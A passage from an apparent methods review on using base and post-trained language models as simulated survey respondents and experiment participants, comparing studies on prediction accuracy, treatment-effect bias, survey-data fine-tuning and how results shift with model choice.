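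However, the account uses "normative" for both the behaviour that raters approve of and the equilibrium of a game. Raters may well prefer cooperation, but the equilibrium of a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma is for both players to betray each other. A model that had learned to expect approved behaviour should do badly there, yet post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons in games of this type. That result fits training towards correct answers better than training towards kindness. Textbooks also discuss such games at length, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that post-training may reinforce the textbook answer.

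Base models may instead predict better because they make better use of the game's history. After the first round, the prompt contains the person's own earlier choices, and pretraining trains models to continue patterns in a document. The study can't separate this explanation from normative bias, because the history also gives people a reason to retaliate. Showing models the history of a different player in the same kind of game would help. If the base models' lead disappeared, it would have come from learning one person's habits.

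### Why the two studies disagree about simple choices

Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every type of experiment, including choices between gambles. Shapira and colleagues found that it improved predictions for lotteries. Both findings can be right because the studies score predictions differently. Binz and colleagues use likelihood, which overconfident predictions lower. Shapira and colleagues use correlation, which measures only whether predictions rise and fall with the human choices, regardless of scale.

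The following invented example has four lotteries, each with a safe and a risky option.

| | People choosing the risky option (%) | Base model's prediction (%) | Post-trained model's prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 30 | 45 | 2 |
| Lottery 2 | 40 | 55 | 5 |
| Lottery 3 | 60 | 45 | 95 |
| Lottery 4 | 70 | 55 | 98 |
| Correlation with people | – | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Negative log-likelihood | – | 0.69 | 1.21 |

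The post-trained model's predictions correlate almost perfectly with how often people choose each lottery. But it assigns only a 2% probability to a choice that 30% of people make, so its likelihood is far worse than that of the base model, which is itself hardly better than chance. The post-trained model is therefore better for finding out which lottery is more popular, while the base model, or the post-trained model corrected for overconfidence, is better for generating a realistic sample of choices.

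The difference in scoring is probably not the whole explanation. In this example, the post-trained model would also have higher accuracy, but Binz and colleagues found lower accuracy after post-training. They measured accuracy across many kinds of choice together, so lotteries could be an exception. The two studies also gave the models different information. A Psych-201 transcript includes the person's earlier choices, but Shapira and colleagues' lottery test presented each problem alone. It then compared the model's prediction with the share of about 30 people who chose each gamble. If base models are better at using earlier choices, they should have an advantage in Psych-201 even on simple gambles.

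### When bias cancels out of a treatment effect

Many experiments aim to measure a treatment effect, the difference that an intervention makes. Researchers randomly assign people to a treatment group or a control group and compare the groups' average answers. A biased model can still estimate this difference correctly, but only if the bias shifts both averages by the same amount.

Write T and C for the true averages in the treatment and control groups, and b_T and b_C for the model's errors in each. The simulated effect is

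(T + b_T) − (C + b_C) = (T − C) + (b_T − b_C).

The first bracket on the right is the true effect and the second is the error, which is zero only if the bias is the same in both arms (b_T = b_C), however large that bias is.

There is little reason to expect post-training to bias answers equally in the control and treatment groups. Suppose 50% of the control group and 60% of the treatment group agree with a statement, so the true effect is 10 points.

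| Change in the model's answers | Control (%) | Treatment (%) | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 15 points more agreement in both arms | 65 | 75 | 10 |
| Odds of agreeing tripled in both arms | 75 | 82 | 7 |
| Shares squared and rescaled in both arms | 50 | 69 | 19 |

A lean that adds the same number of points to both arms cancels out of the difference between them. A lean that multiplies the odds in both arms by the same factor still changes the difference, because it has less room to raise a share that is already high. Narrowing nearly doubles the effect here, but it shrinks effects near the ends of the scale, where a true rise from 90% to 95% becomes a rise of less than one point.

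The bias can also depend on the treatment itself. A chat model may refuse or soften its answers only after reading the treatment text, or it may recognise a famous experiment and give the published result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested classic psychological effects on language models and found both problems. Some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, and one appeared only if the model agreed to take part. It also reports that a single sentence of persona description could erase, weaken or reverse an effect.

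The same algebra applies when models grade people's work. A model can agree well with human graders overall and still mark one group too harshly. In *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), eight models scored student essays from an experiment on teaching writing, in which human graders had found an effect of 0.44. All eight models' scores showed a positive effect, but its size varied substantially. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones, at 0.73, produced a rather modest effect, and the largest effect came from a model with a correlation of 0.65.

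### Predicted and measured treatment effects

The best-known test of predicted effects is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. It covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects. GPT-4 simulated people's responses in each arm. The simulated differences between arms had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and human forecasters did no better.

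As with lotteries, predictions can correlate highly with the real effects and still be the wrong size, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. Bickley, an economics and finance researcher at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary on the later journal version that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. GPT-4 was therefore useful for choosing the more effective of two messages, but a researcher who used its predictions to decide how many people to recruit for an experiment would recruit too few. Bickley adds that averaging GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts gave better predictions than either alone.

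The choice of model already mattered greatly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked both models to forecast the effects in a study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects and GPT-3.5's had a correlation of 0.07, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts.

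Later studies compare more models, and most find that models get the direction of effects right more often than the size. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) ran nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order, with 11 instruction-tuned models. The models largely reproduced the direction and significance of the human results, but the spread and shape of their answers often differed from people's. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) repeated an experiment on how accurate people think a claim is. The models reproduced several of the effects, but the size of each effect and the factors that strengthened or weakened it varied from model to model.

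No model seems to be best at predicting both the direction and the size of effects. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) scores models separately on whether they reach the same conclusion as the human study (from 0 to 1) and on whether their effects have the right size (from −1 to 1). Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score for conclusions, 0.53, but scored only 0.14 for size. The models tended either to replicate an effect closely or to miss it almost entirely, which the average score does not show. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), which uses the same two scores on 10 models, found that agreement with people also depended on how the researchers set up the simulated participants.

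Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, show why it is risky for a researcher without experimental results to choose a model by how realistic its individual answers are. They used data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in an experiment with 11 ways of encouraging concern about the climate. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku simulated each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action on scales from 0 to 100.

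The models missed individual answers by 24 to 26 points on average, about as much as simple regressions fitted to human data, which missed by 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of treatment effects were off by about 9 points, roughly twice the regressions' error of just over 4. Two methods can therefore predict individual answers about equally well but differ widely on treatment effects. Because the regressions learned from human answers, the comparison doesn't show that a regression could replace a language model where no such data exist.

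Li and Ji tested which prompt gave the most realistic answers, using 5,093 people from the control group, because a researcher who had not yet run the experiment would have no treated people to compare with. Showing the model example answers from similar people did best for all three models, but it increased the error in the treatment effects in eight of nine cases. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the effect on environmental action rose from 8 to 44 points. The formula above shows how this can happen. Errors of 15 points in both groups cancel out, but if a better prompt reduces the control group's error to 5 and leaves the treated group's at 15, the estimated effect is wrong by 10.

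A different prompt had the model reason from a person's values and beliefs to their actions. It reduced the error in eight of the nine cases, to between 5 and 6 points overall. Its effect on realism was mixed, so a researcher looking only at realism could easily have rejected the prompt.

The models were particularly poor at simulating action. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with action (0.11). In GPT-4o-mini's answers the correlation was 0.39, and the prompt about values raised it to 0.75. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite, the simulated effects on belief and policy support generally fell, but those on action moved in no consistent direction. The models seem to predict people's actions partly from their beliefs, although real people often don't act on what they believe.

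These studies provide little evidence on whether base models would estimate treatment effects better. Li and Ji used three chat models, and Zhang, Zhang and Zhao chose instruction-tuned models because they assumed that human feedback makes a model's judgments more human-like. The findings on Psych-201 cast doubt on that assumption, but a model that predicts single responses better could still have unequal biases in the two arms of an experiment, which would distort its estimate of the treatment effect.

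A researcher can also ask a model to predict an experiment's effect directly, without simulating the participants. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their experiments. The paper compared the forecasts with results that came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have read them in training. Across 3,068 effects from 39 papers, the forecasts were substantially more accurate than predicting no effect or using the average effect from other papers.

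## Matching the model to the intended application

The best model for forecasting an experiment's effect may be a poor choice for simulating its participants. Lyman and colleagues make a similar point about social science in general, distinguishing three goals a researcher may have: expressing a particular viewpoint, producing text with a fixed structure, and reproducing the distribution of attitudes in a population.

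### Three research goals

Some studies need a model to hold one position while it talks to a real person, such as an experiment on changing people's minds about conspiracy theories. The model has to express the view reliably, but it doesn't have to express it at the same rate as people do. Researchers can therefore choose a model without human data, by running the prompts on several models and counting how often the view appears. Base models are better suited to expressing hostile opinions about groups, which post-trained models tend to refuse or soften. Post-trained models may suit roles that depend on facts, because they may make up less. Lyman and colleagues also cite earlier work in which base models had trouble with unusual combinations, such as a persona whose opinion is rare in their party.

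Other studies need a fixed structure, such as a made-up news article of a set length, or persuasive messages that differ in their argument but not in their length or tone. Instruction tuning clearly helps here. Lyman and colleagues recommend generating test replies and checking how many follow the required structure, which requires defining compliance beforehand. Human data are optional, but they can show whether the model follows the instructions more strictly than people do.

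Reproducing a distribution of attitudes is the hardest of the three goals because the answers have to be right in both form and content. Lyman and colleagues suggest first testing whether a model can do the task at all, then comparing its answers with a human sample, even a small one. They don't expect either kind of model to perform better in general. One reason is that this goal covers two tasks, emulation and estimation, and post-training affects them differently.

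### Emulating respondents or estimating shares

Grief-Albert and colleagues tested both tasks on the same three pairs of base and post-trained models, using the same 59 four-option questions about economics from a 2019 Pew survey. The models answered for the American public and for six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes. For emulation, each model gave 100 free-text answers to every question for each population. For estimation, it stated the percentage of people who would choose each option. The table shows the average distance from the real answers.

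| Model | Emulation, total variation | Estimation, total variation | Emulation, Wasserstein | Estimation, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 | 0.457 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 | 0.703 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.415 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.285 | 0.573 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
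| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 | 0.643 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.142 | – | 0.267 |
| Equal shares | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.582 |

The base models were better at emulation in all three pairs and for all seven populations. The post-trained models were better at estimation in the two larger pairs, and the two 7B models were about even. The post-trained 7B model estimated the views of the whole public better than its base model did (0.175 against 0.235), but it did much worse for very conservative people (0.370 against 0.268).

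Base models did best at emulation partly because the post-trained models did so badly. On total variation distance, the base models barely beat giving every option an equal share, and the largest did slightly worse than that. All three beat equal shares for Democrats and for very liberal people, but none did for Republicans or very conservative people. The models' own errors differed much less between these groups. The results differed mainly because the two right-leaning groups were more evenly divided on these questions, so equal shares came closer to their answers. The base models did better on Wasserstein distance, beating equal shares in 20 of 21 comparisons. When they chose the wrong option, it was often next to the right one.

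A researcher who only needs the share of respondents giving each answer should probably have a model state percentages instead of emulating. The best emulator in the table has a total variation distance of 0.248, compared with 0.185 for the post-trained 32B model and 0.142 for Claude Opus 4.6 when they stated percentages. Emulation is useful when a study needs individual answers, such as free-text replies, or agents that interact with each other.

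Emulation also has to reproduce the differences between groups accurately. The base models showed gaps about 70% as large as the real ones, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. If two groups really differ by 20 points on a yes-or-no question, the base models would show a gap of about 14 points and the post-trained models about 40.

Grief-Albert and colleagues also checked whether the groups that differ most in reality differed most in the simulation. The correlation was between 0.61 and 0.75 for base models and between 0.35 and 0.59 for post-trained ones. In the 32B pair, it was nearly the same for the base model (0.61) and the post-trained model (0.59), so post-training changed the size of the gaps but barely changed their order.

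Base models also have a practical drawback, since between 13% and 21% of their replies, depending on the model, didn't fit any of the survey's options. If some opinions lead to unusable replies more often than others, discarding these replies biases the sample just as refusals do.

The base and post-trained models received different prompts, and the post-trained ones ran at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. The base models were still better at emulation when Grief-Albert and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters from Qwen3 models of several sizes. However, all the questions concern economics, and the models' training text extends about five years past the survey, so some of the measured error may be real change in public opinion.

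### SimBench

In the largest comparison of models on this kind of task, post-training seems to help. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of human answers and tests 45 models on them. The datasets include opinion surveys from several continents, personality tests, moral dilemmas, gambles and ratings of jokes. One set of 7,167 test cases covers the answers of a broad population, and another set of 6,343 covers those of specific groups.

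The score compares a model with equal shares:

S = 100 × (1 − distance of the model from people / distance of equal shares from people),

where both distances are total variation distances. A perfect match scores 100, equal shares score 0, and anything worse is negative. In the earlier example, people answered 40/30/20/10, and equal shares had a distance of 0.20. A model with a distance of 0.12 would score 40, and Model A, with a distance of 0.30, would score −50. The formula fails when people split exactly evenly, because it then divides by zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average distance of equal shares over the whole dataset.

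Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score, 40.80. The highest-scoring models from other developers were GPT-4.1 with 34.55 and DeepSeek-R1 with 34.52. Ten of the 45 models scored below zero. These models are now old, and there seem to be no published SimBench scores for current ones. Applying the formula to the average distances from the Pew questions above gives Claude Opus 4.6 about 48, but this isn't comparable with the SimBench ranking because SimBench keeps "refused" as an option in some of its Pew questions, while Grief-Albert and colleagues removed it. Few people choose "refused", so including it makes it easier to beat a baseline that gives every option an equal share.

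Whether post-training raised the score depended mostly on the size of the model, as some of the pairs show.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.7 | 18.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |

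This fits the Pew results, where the 7B pair was the exception at estimation. It does not contradict the base models' lead at emulation, because Hu and colleagues tested the two kinds of model differently. They read the probability that base models gave each answer letter, but asked post-trained models what percentage of the group would choose each option. The ranking therefore compares post-trained models as estimators with base models doing something close to emulation.

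They had good reason to do this, because every post-trained model they tried did much worse when they read its answer letters instead, and many scored far below zero. The comparison lets each kind of model use a method that suits it, but a high score isn't evidence that a model would make a good simulated respondent. Base models may also have scored lower than they could have, since in the Pew study the two larger base models had a smaller total variation distance when they stated percentages than when they emulated people.

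Two other findings help with choosing an estimator. Across eight models, the SimBench score correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, but only at 0.71 with users' ratings in Chatbot Arena. More reasoning before the answer made little difference, raising o4-mini's score by about one point and lowering Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by about one.

The topic mattered more. Even the best models often did worse than a baseline that gives every answer an equal share when the questions covered conspiracy beliefs, manipulative attitudes or how funny people find jokes. The top five models also lost between 1 and 5 points when they answered for a specific group instead of a whole population. The average loss was largest for groups defined by how religious they are (10 points) and smallest for groups defined by gender (1 point). Hu and colleagues chose questions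 on which groups differ strongly, so the loss would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

### Questions on which people agree or disagree

Hu and colleagues also tested how the effect of post-training varies with disagreement among people, which they measured by normalised entropy (entropy divided by its maximum for that number of options, so it runs from 0 to 1). In 13 pairs of models, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement increased and reached zero at a normalised entropy of about 0.8. Above that, post-training lowered the score.

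A two-option question reaches 0.8 when people split about 76 to 24, and a four-option question reaches it when they split 55/25/15/5. People are more evenly divided than this on many questions pollsters care about.

Base models may do better on divisive questions because they spread their answers evenly across the options. A model that gave every option an equal share would do well where people are divided and badly where they agree, and the base models' errors did fall as people's answers became more even. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with census questions that base models can give near-equal shares whatever the question is. A researcher with a divisive question should therefore check that a base model's answers are closer to people's answers than equal shares would be, and that they change when the question or the group changes.

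Hu and colleagues then used two regressions to separate a gain and a loss that both come from post-training. The first estimates that post-training lowers the normalised entropy of a model's answers by 0.11. The second estimates that a one-unit increase in entropy adds 15.6 points, and that post-training adds 6.46 points when entropy stays the same. The loss from narrower answers is 0.11 times 15.6, or 1.74 points using unrounded figures, which leaves a net gain of 4.72 points. Both regressions control for the dataset, the model family and how much people disagreed.

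They attribute the gain of 6.46 points mainly to better instruction following. But only the post-trained models stated percentages, so some of the gain may come from asking for percentages, and the regressions can't separate that effect from the effect of training. The loss of 1.74 points probably also understates the loss for a silicon sample, because stating percentages avoids much of the narrowing that occurs when a post-trained model answers as one person after another.

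### Training on survey results

A researcher can train a model for the task instead of choosing between a base model and an assistant. Centaur, the model trained on choices in psychology experiments, scored 8.5 on SimBench, compared with 1.2 for its base model. Surveys are a more direct source of training data because they record how a whole group answered each question.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*. They collected 3,229 questions from Pew surveys, with the answers of 22 groups of Americans, and trained four base models on them. The prompt names a group and asks a question, and the model's probabilities for the answer letters are its prediction. Training minimises the KL divergence between the group's shares and the model's,

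Σ h log(h/m),

where h is the share of the group that chose an answer and m is the model's share. Unlike ordinary instruction tuning with its single replies, this rewards the model for reproducing the group's shares. The sum also grows quickly if the model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose, which discourages collapse.

Suh and colleagues then tested the models on Pew topics that were not in the training data and on the General Social Survey, which another institution runs. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance for their smallest and largest models.

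| Prediction | New Pew topics | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on surveys | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, trained on surveys | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Random sample of the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The trained 7B model came closer to the real answers than the 70B model that had only a prompt, so survey training helped more than a tenfold increase in size. Suh and colleagues report that the distance from the real answers fell by up to 46%, although the distances in their main comparison imply at most 42%. Even the best of the trained models was about three times as far from the real answers as a second sample of people would be. A quarter of the training data produced about three quarters of the improvement, so more data would help slowly.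 They estimate that reducing Mistral 7B's distance on the Pew topics from 0.096 to 0.07 would take 25 times as much data.

The improvement carried over to groups missing from the training data, such as people aged 18 to 29. Suh and colleagues checked whether the trained model used the group in the prompt or had just learned what Americans in general say. They compared its predictions for each level of education with the real answers at every other level. The mismatch grew with the difference in education, as it does between real people. The same model without survey training did not show this pattern.

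Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used almost the same method for whole countries in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. They trained seven models on World Values Survey results from 46 countries and tested them on other countries and questions. On their similarity scale, where 1 means identical answers, this training raised the base version of Llama 3 8B from 0.765 to 0.812 and the instruction-tuned version from 0.613 to 0.823. With enough survey data, it may hardly matter which version a researcher starts from.

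However, much of that improvement did not depend on the country. When Cao and colleagues replaced the country in the test prompts with a random one, the two trained models still scored 0.787 and 0.786. The base version therefore kept about half of its gain with the wrong country name, and the instruction-tuned version kept about four fifths. The models had probably learned how survey answers are usually distributed across the options. The answers of all seven models, trained or not, also varied less between countries than people's answers do.

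The trained instruction-tuned version handled new countries better than new questions. In 11 middle-income countries left out of the training, it scored 0.890 on questions it had seen for other countries and 0.784 on new ones. This limits the method's value, because researchers usually want to simulate answers to questions that nobody has asked before.

Training can also make the spread of a model's answers more realistic without making the answers more accurate. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* compared an ordinary model with two versions trained on earlier survey data, using 22 new questions. The average variance rose from 0.06 to 0.09 with training, close to the 0.10 found in people. But the trained versions were slightly worse at ranking the questions by their average answer, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.64 instead of 0.71. The simulated answers differed significantly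 from the human ones on 20 of the 22 questions for the ordinary model, and on 21 and all 22 for the two trained versions. Significance tests can detect small differences when samples are large, but these results are no evidence that training brought the full distributions closer to the human ones.

### Simulated conversations

Some researchers need simulated people who can hold a conversation, for example to test a chatbot before real users try it. Kang and colleagues argue that such a simulation should include the vague, resistant and off-topic messages that people write, and that post-training removes many of these. But base models also do poorly on conversation benchmarks such as UserLLM. *OdysSim* (2026) reports UserLLM scores of 31.0 for an 8B base model and 46.0 for an instruction-tuned model of the same size. An 8B model trained specifically to simulate human behaviour scored 90.1,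 compared with 65.3 for GPT-5.5.

The specialised model did not lead on every kind of task. On Hitom, which tests reasoning about what people think other people believe, it scored 79 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 93. Part of its training kept only the highest-scoring replies. This is a sensible way to make each reply more convincing, but it could narrow the range of people the model can play, and these benchmark scores would not show that narrowing.

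### Model types by application

The table shows which kind of model the evidence favours for each application. "Elicitation" means how the researcher gets an answer from the model.

| Application | Suitable model | Elicitation | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing a hostile or unpopular view | Base | Unfinished first-person text | Replies that wander off or contradict the persona |
| Expressing a view that relies on facts | Post-trained | Instruction to play a role | Refusals, commentary and softened opinions |
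| Text with a fixed structure | Post-trained | Written instructions, checked against rules set beforehand | Correct format with unrealistic content |
| Varied individual answers | Base | Interview transcript, sampled many times | Unusable replies, and answers no better than equal shares |
| Shares of answers in a population | Large post-trained | Request for the percentage choosing each option | Plausible but wrong percentages, and no individual respondents |
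| Shares of answers where similar surveys exist | Either kind, trained on survey results | Probabilities of the answer letters | Weak results on new questions, and too little difference between groups |
| Conversation with a simulated person | Trained on human behaviour | Several turns of dialogue | Convincing replies from too narrow a range of people |

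## How far results move when the model is changed

Researchers who know which kind of model a study needs still have many to choose from. To estimate population shares, for example, one might pick the strongest commercial model, another a cheaper one, and a third an open model that anyone can download and rerun. All three choices are defensible, but they can lead to different findings. In the South Korean reactor poll, changing only the model roughly tripled support for resuming construction.

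### Choosing a model after seeing the results

A researcher who tries several models before writing up a study can pick the one whose answers look best. Psychologists know this problem from human experiments, where researchers may decide which participants to exclude or which outcome to report after seeing the data. If ten configurations are defensible and each has an independent 5% chance of showing an effect that doesn't exist, the chance that at least one shows it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

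The problem is worse with silicon samples because another attempt costs little and the samples can be very large. With 10,000 simulated respondents, a correlation of only 0.02 is statistically significant at the 5% level. Many such correlations will come from the model's own biases, which adding more simulated respondents does not remove. Even an honest researcher who gets implausible answers from one model may decide that it is unsuitable and move on to the next, until the answers match what they expected.

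Readers of published papers often can't tell whether a result depends on the choice of model. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers from leading journals and found 27 that used language models to measure something about people or society. Only two simulated survey participants, and most of the others labelled texts. Many of the 27 left out the exact prompt, the model version or the sampling settings, and researchers often justified their choices by intuition or by examples from other tasks.

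A specification curve shows how a result varies with these choices. The researcher runs every defensible configuration and plots the results in order of size, with marks under each point showing the model, prompt and settings used. A flat curve means the result hardly depends on the choices. If the curve crosses zero, a researcher with a different but equally defensible configuration could have reported the opposite finding. If the marks for one model cluster at one end, that model probably shifts the result in that direction.

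### The same 85 people under 252 configurations

Cummins drew such curves for a plausible social psychology question, whether people who believe the world is just also tend to prefer white Americans to Black Americans. The human data came from 85 people who answered six questions on belief in a just world and rated their gut feelings towards both groups. Nine models then simulated each of these people, with settings and prompts varied to give 252 configurations in total.

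| Criterion | People | Silicon samples |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two scales | 0.26 | −0.40 to 0.78 |
| Correlation with people's real scores, just-world scale | – | −0.24 to 0.40 |
| Correlation with people's real scores, gut feelings | – | −0.29 to 0.22 |
| Wasserstein distance, just-world scale | 0.05 between random halves | 0.19 on average |
| Wasserstein distance, gut feelings | 0.03 between random halves | 0.07 on average |

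The range in the first row comes from 232 configurations. Most of the others gave every participant the same score on at least one scale, so a correlation could not be calculated. The most accurate configuration had a correlation of 0.24 and used GPT-3.5 with a temperature of 1, full demographic details and one question per call. With everything else unchanged, the correlation was 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

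No configuration was best on every criterion, and those that did well on one often did poorly on another. Configurations that ranked people more accurately on the just-world scale tended to match the distribution of answers on that scale more closely, but they also tended to be further off on the correlation between the scales. How well a configuration matched the distribution on one scale was not significantly related to how well it matched the distribution on the other.

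The average correlation across all 252 configurations was 0.21, close to the human value, but another equally sensible set of configurations would have given a different average. Cummins ran the five models with a temperature setting at four temperatures each, so they made up 180 of the configurations, while the four models with a reasoning setting made up only 72.

### How much the small human sample explains

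With only 85 people, the human correlation is itself uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.45. To see how much this matters, Cummins split the people into random halves 1,000 times and used the correlation in one half to predict the correlation in the other. The median error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the silicon samples, so a typical silicon sample predicted the human correlation about as well as a sample of 42 real people did.

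This is a good reply to the charge that silicon samples are inaccurate, but it doesn't explain why their results vary so much. All the configurations simulated the same 85 people. Even at a temperature of zero, where little randomness remains, results from the 31 usable configurations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.37. Results from separate samples of 85 real people would have a standard deviation of only about 0.10.

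A configuration can also easily look good by luck. The best one in this comparison came closer than the human half-sample in 89% of the splits that could be evaluated. It used GPT-5-nano with no demographic information, so every simulated participant had the same prompt and the correlation came entirely from variation between calls. The match is probably a coincidence, because nothing in that procedure represents the 85 people.

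At this sample size, choosing the configuration that best matched real people did not ensure that it would match them in other data. Cummins picked the configuration that came closest in one half of the sample, where its result was 0.169 and the human result was 0.165. In the other half, the same configuration's result was −0.02 and the human result was 0.357.

### A published result under 66 configurations

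In a second study, Cummins reused a test in which Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 predict one survey answer from a respondent's other answers. He used 500 of the original respondents and 66 configurations, which combined four newer models with different settings, three prompt styles and two amounts of background information. For every pair of questions, he calculated how strongly the answers were associated among the human respondents and in the silicon sample, then correlated the two sets of values. For GPT-3's original answers, this correlation was 0.72.

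The new configurations scored between 0.23 and 0.84, with a median of 0.58. A researcher who ran only one of them could have concluded that the method works well or that it barely works, depending on the configuration. The highest score came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5, with a narrative description of the respondent and all the background information. The lowest came from Llama 3.3 at a temperature of zero, with the original interview format and less information.

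Cummins could score only 53 of the 66 configurations, because some models refused to predict a respondent's sex, age or race. One of the 53 had complete answers for only six respondents, but scores still ranged from 0.23 to 0.78 among configurations with complete answers for at least 100. When Cummins dropped these three questions, all 66 could be scored and the range widened to 0.01 to 0.86.

GPT-3 still came closest to the actual size of the associations, with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.08 to 0.19 for the 53 newer configurations. This fits the evidence that models with less post-training make better simulated respondents, although the comparison also involves different prompts and fewer people.

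A good result in one study also did little to predict a good result in the other. With full background information and a temperature of 1.5, GPT-3.5 was the best choice for the election survey. In the study of just-world beliefs, the same model and settings did worse than almost three quarters of the configurations on the correlation between the scales.

### Separating the model from the prompt and persona

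Cummins's ranges combine the effects of every choice, so we can't tell from them how much of the movement comes from the model. When he tested some of the choices separately, the amount of demographic detail made a significant difference on four of five measures of accuracy, and the grouping of the questions on one. Whether the model was a reasoning model made a significant difference on two, both about the distribution of answers. But this last test sorts nine models into two classes, so it can't show differences between models in the same class.

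A better way to isolate the model's effect is to change only the model. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) did this with 114 simulated industrial workers and a 24-item workplace questionnaire. When two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, simulated the same worker, they gave the same answer to an item only 34.1% of the time. Their answers differed by 0.77 points on average on a five-point scale. Because one model's answers can also vary between runs, the study repeated the questionnaire for 32 of the workers, running it three times with each model. Answers differed by 0.42 points more between the models than between repeated runs of one model.

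The differences are just as clear when more models are compared. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 47 language models the same prompt and the profiles of the same 100 Lithuanian employees, who had answered 68 questions about their work. They scored each set of simulated answers from 0 to 1 on a weighted average of five comparisons with human data, including the distribution of answers and the correlations between questions. The scores ranged from 0.510 to 0.813, with a median of 0.695. The real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.886 against the full sample of 263.

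These scores separate good models from poor ones, but the human sample was too small to show which of the good ones is best, as in Cummins's first study. Twelve models were within the margin of error of the top-scoring model. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used only the 100 employees as the standard, eight models scored higher than a typical second group of 100 real people.

Results can also change when the model stays the same. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested 14 "decision models", a type released in autumn 2026 that gives a probability for every answer option instead of writing text. The researcher has to turn these probabilities into one answer per person. For a model called Jev 1.13, rounding the average answer gave a score of 0.681, which would rank 27th among the 47 text-writing models. Taking the most probable answer gave 0.786, which would rank fifth. Drawing answers at random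 according to the probabilities brought all 14 models closer to the human distribution of answers but weakened the match to the correlations between questions.

In at least one study, the choice of model hardly mattered. *Stable Personas* (2026) measured how strongly simulated people expressed an assigned persona in separate conversations. The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variation in their self-reports, the prompt design for 0.5% and the model for 0.3%. The personas were meant to differ in intensity, so any model that followed instructions would produce most of that variation. A demographic profile, by contrast, does not specify what the person thinks about a topic such as nuclear power. The model has to infer that opinion from the demographics, and different models do so differently.

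### Three models with and without refusal training

Post-training can also affect similar models in different ways. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a telephone survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 elections. They had three open models predict each respondent's answers to 14 questions, given the person's demographic details, their answers to 28 other questions, and the overall distribution of answers to the 14. They then repeated the test with variants of the same models that lacked refusal training.

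| Model | Change in accuracy (points) | Spread, original | Spread, no refusal training | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, no refusal training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.1 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 52.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −2.3 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 47.6 | 45.4 |
| gpt-oss 120B | −6.1 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 51.3 | 45.2 |

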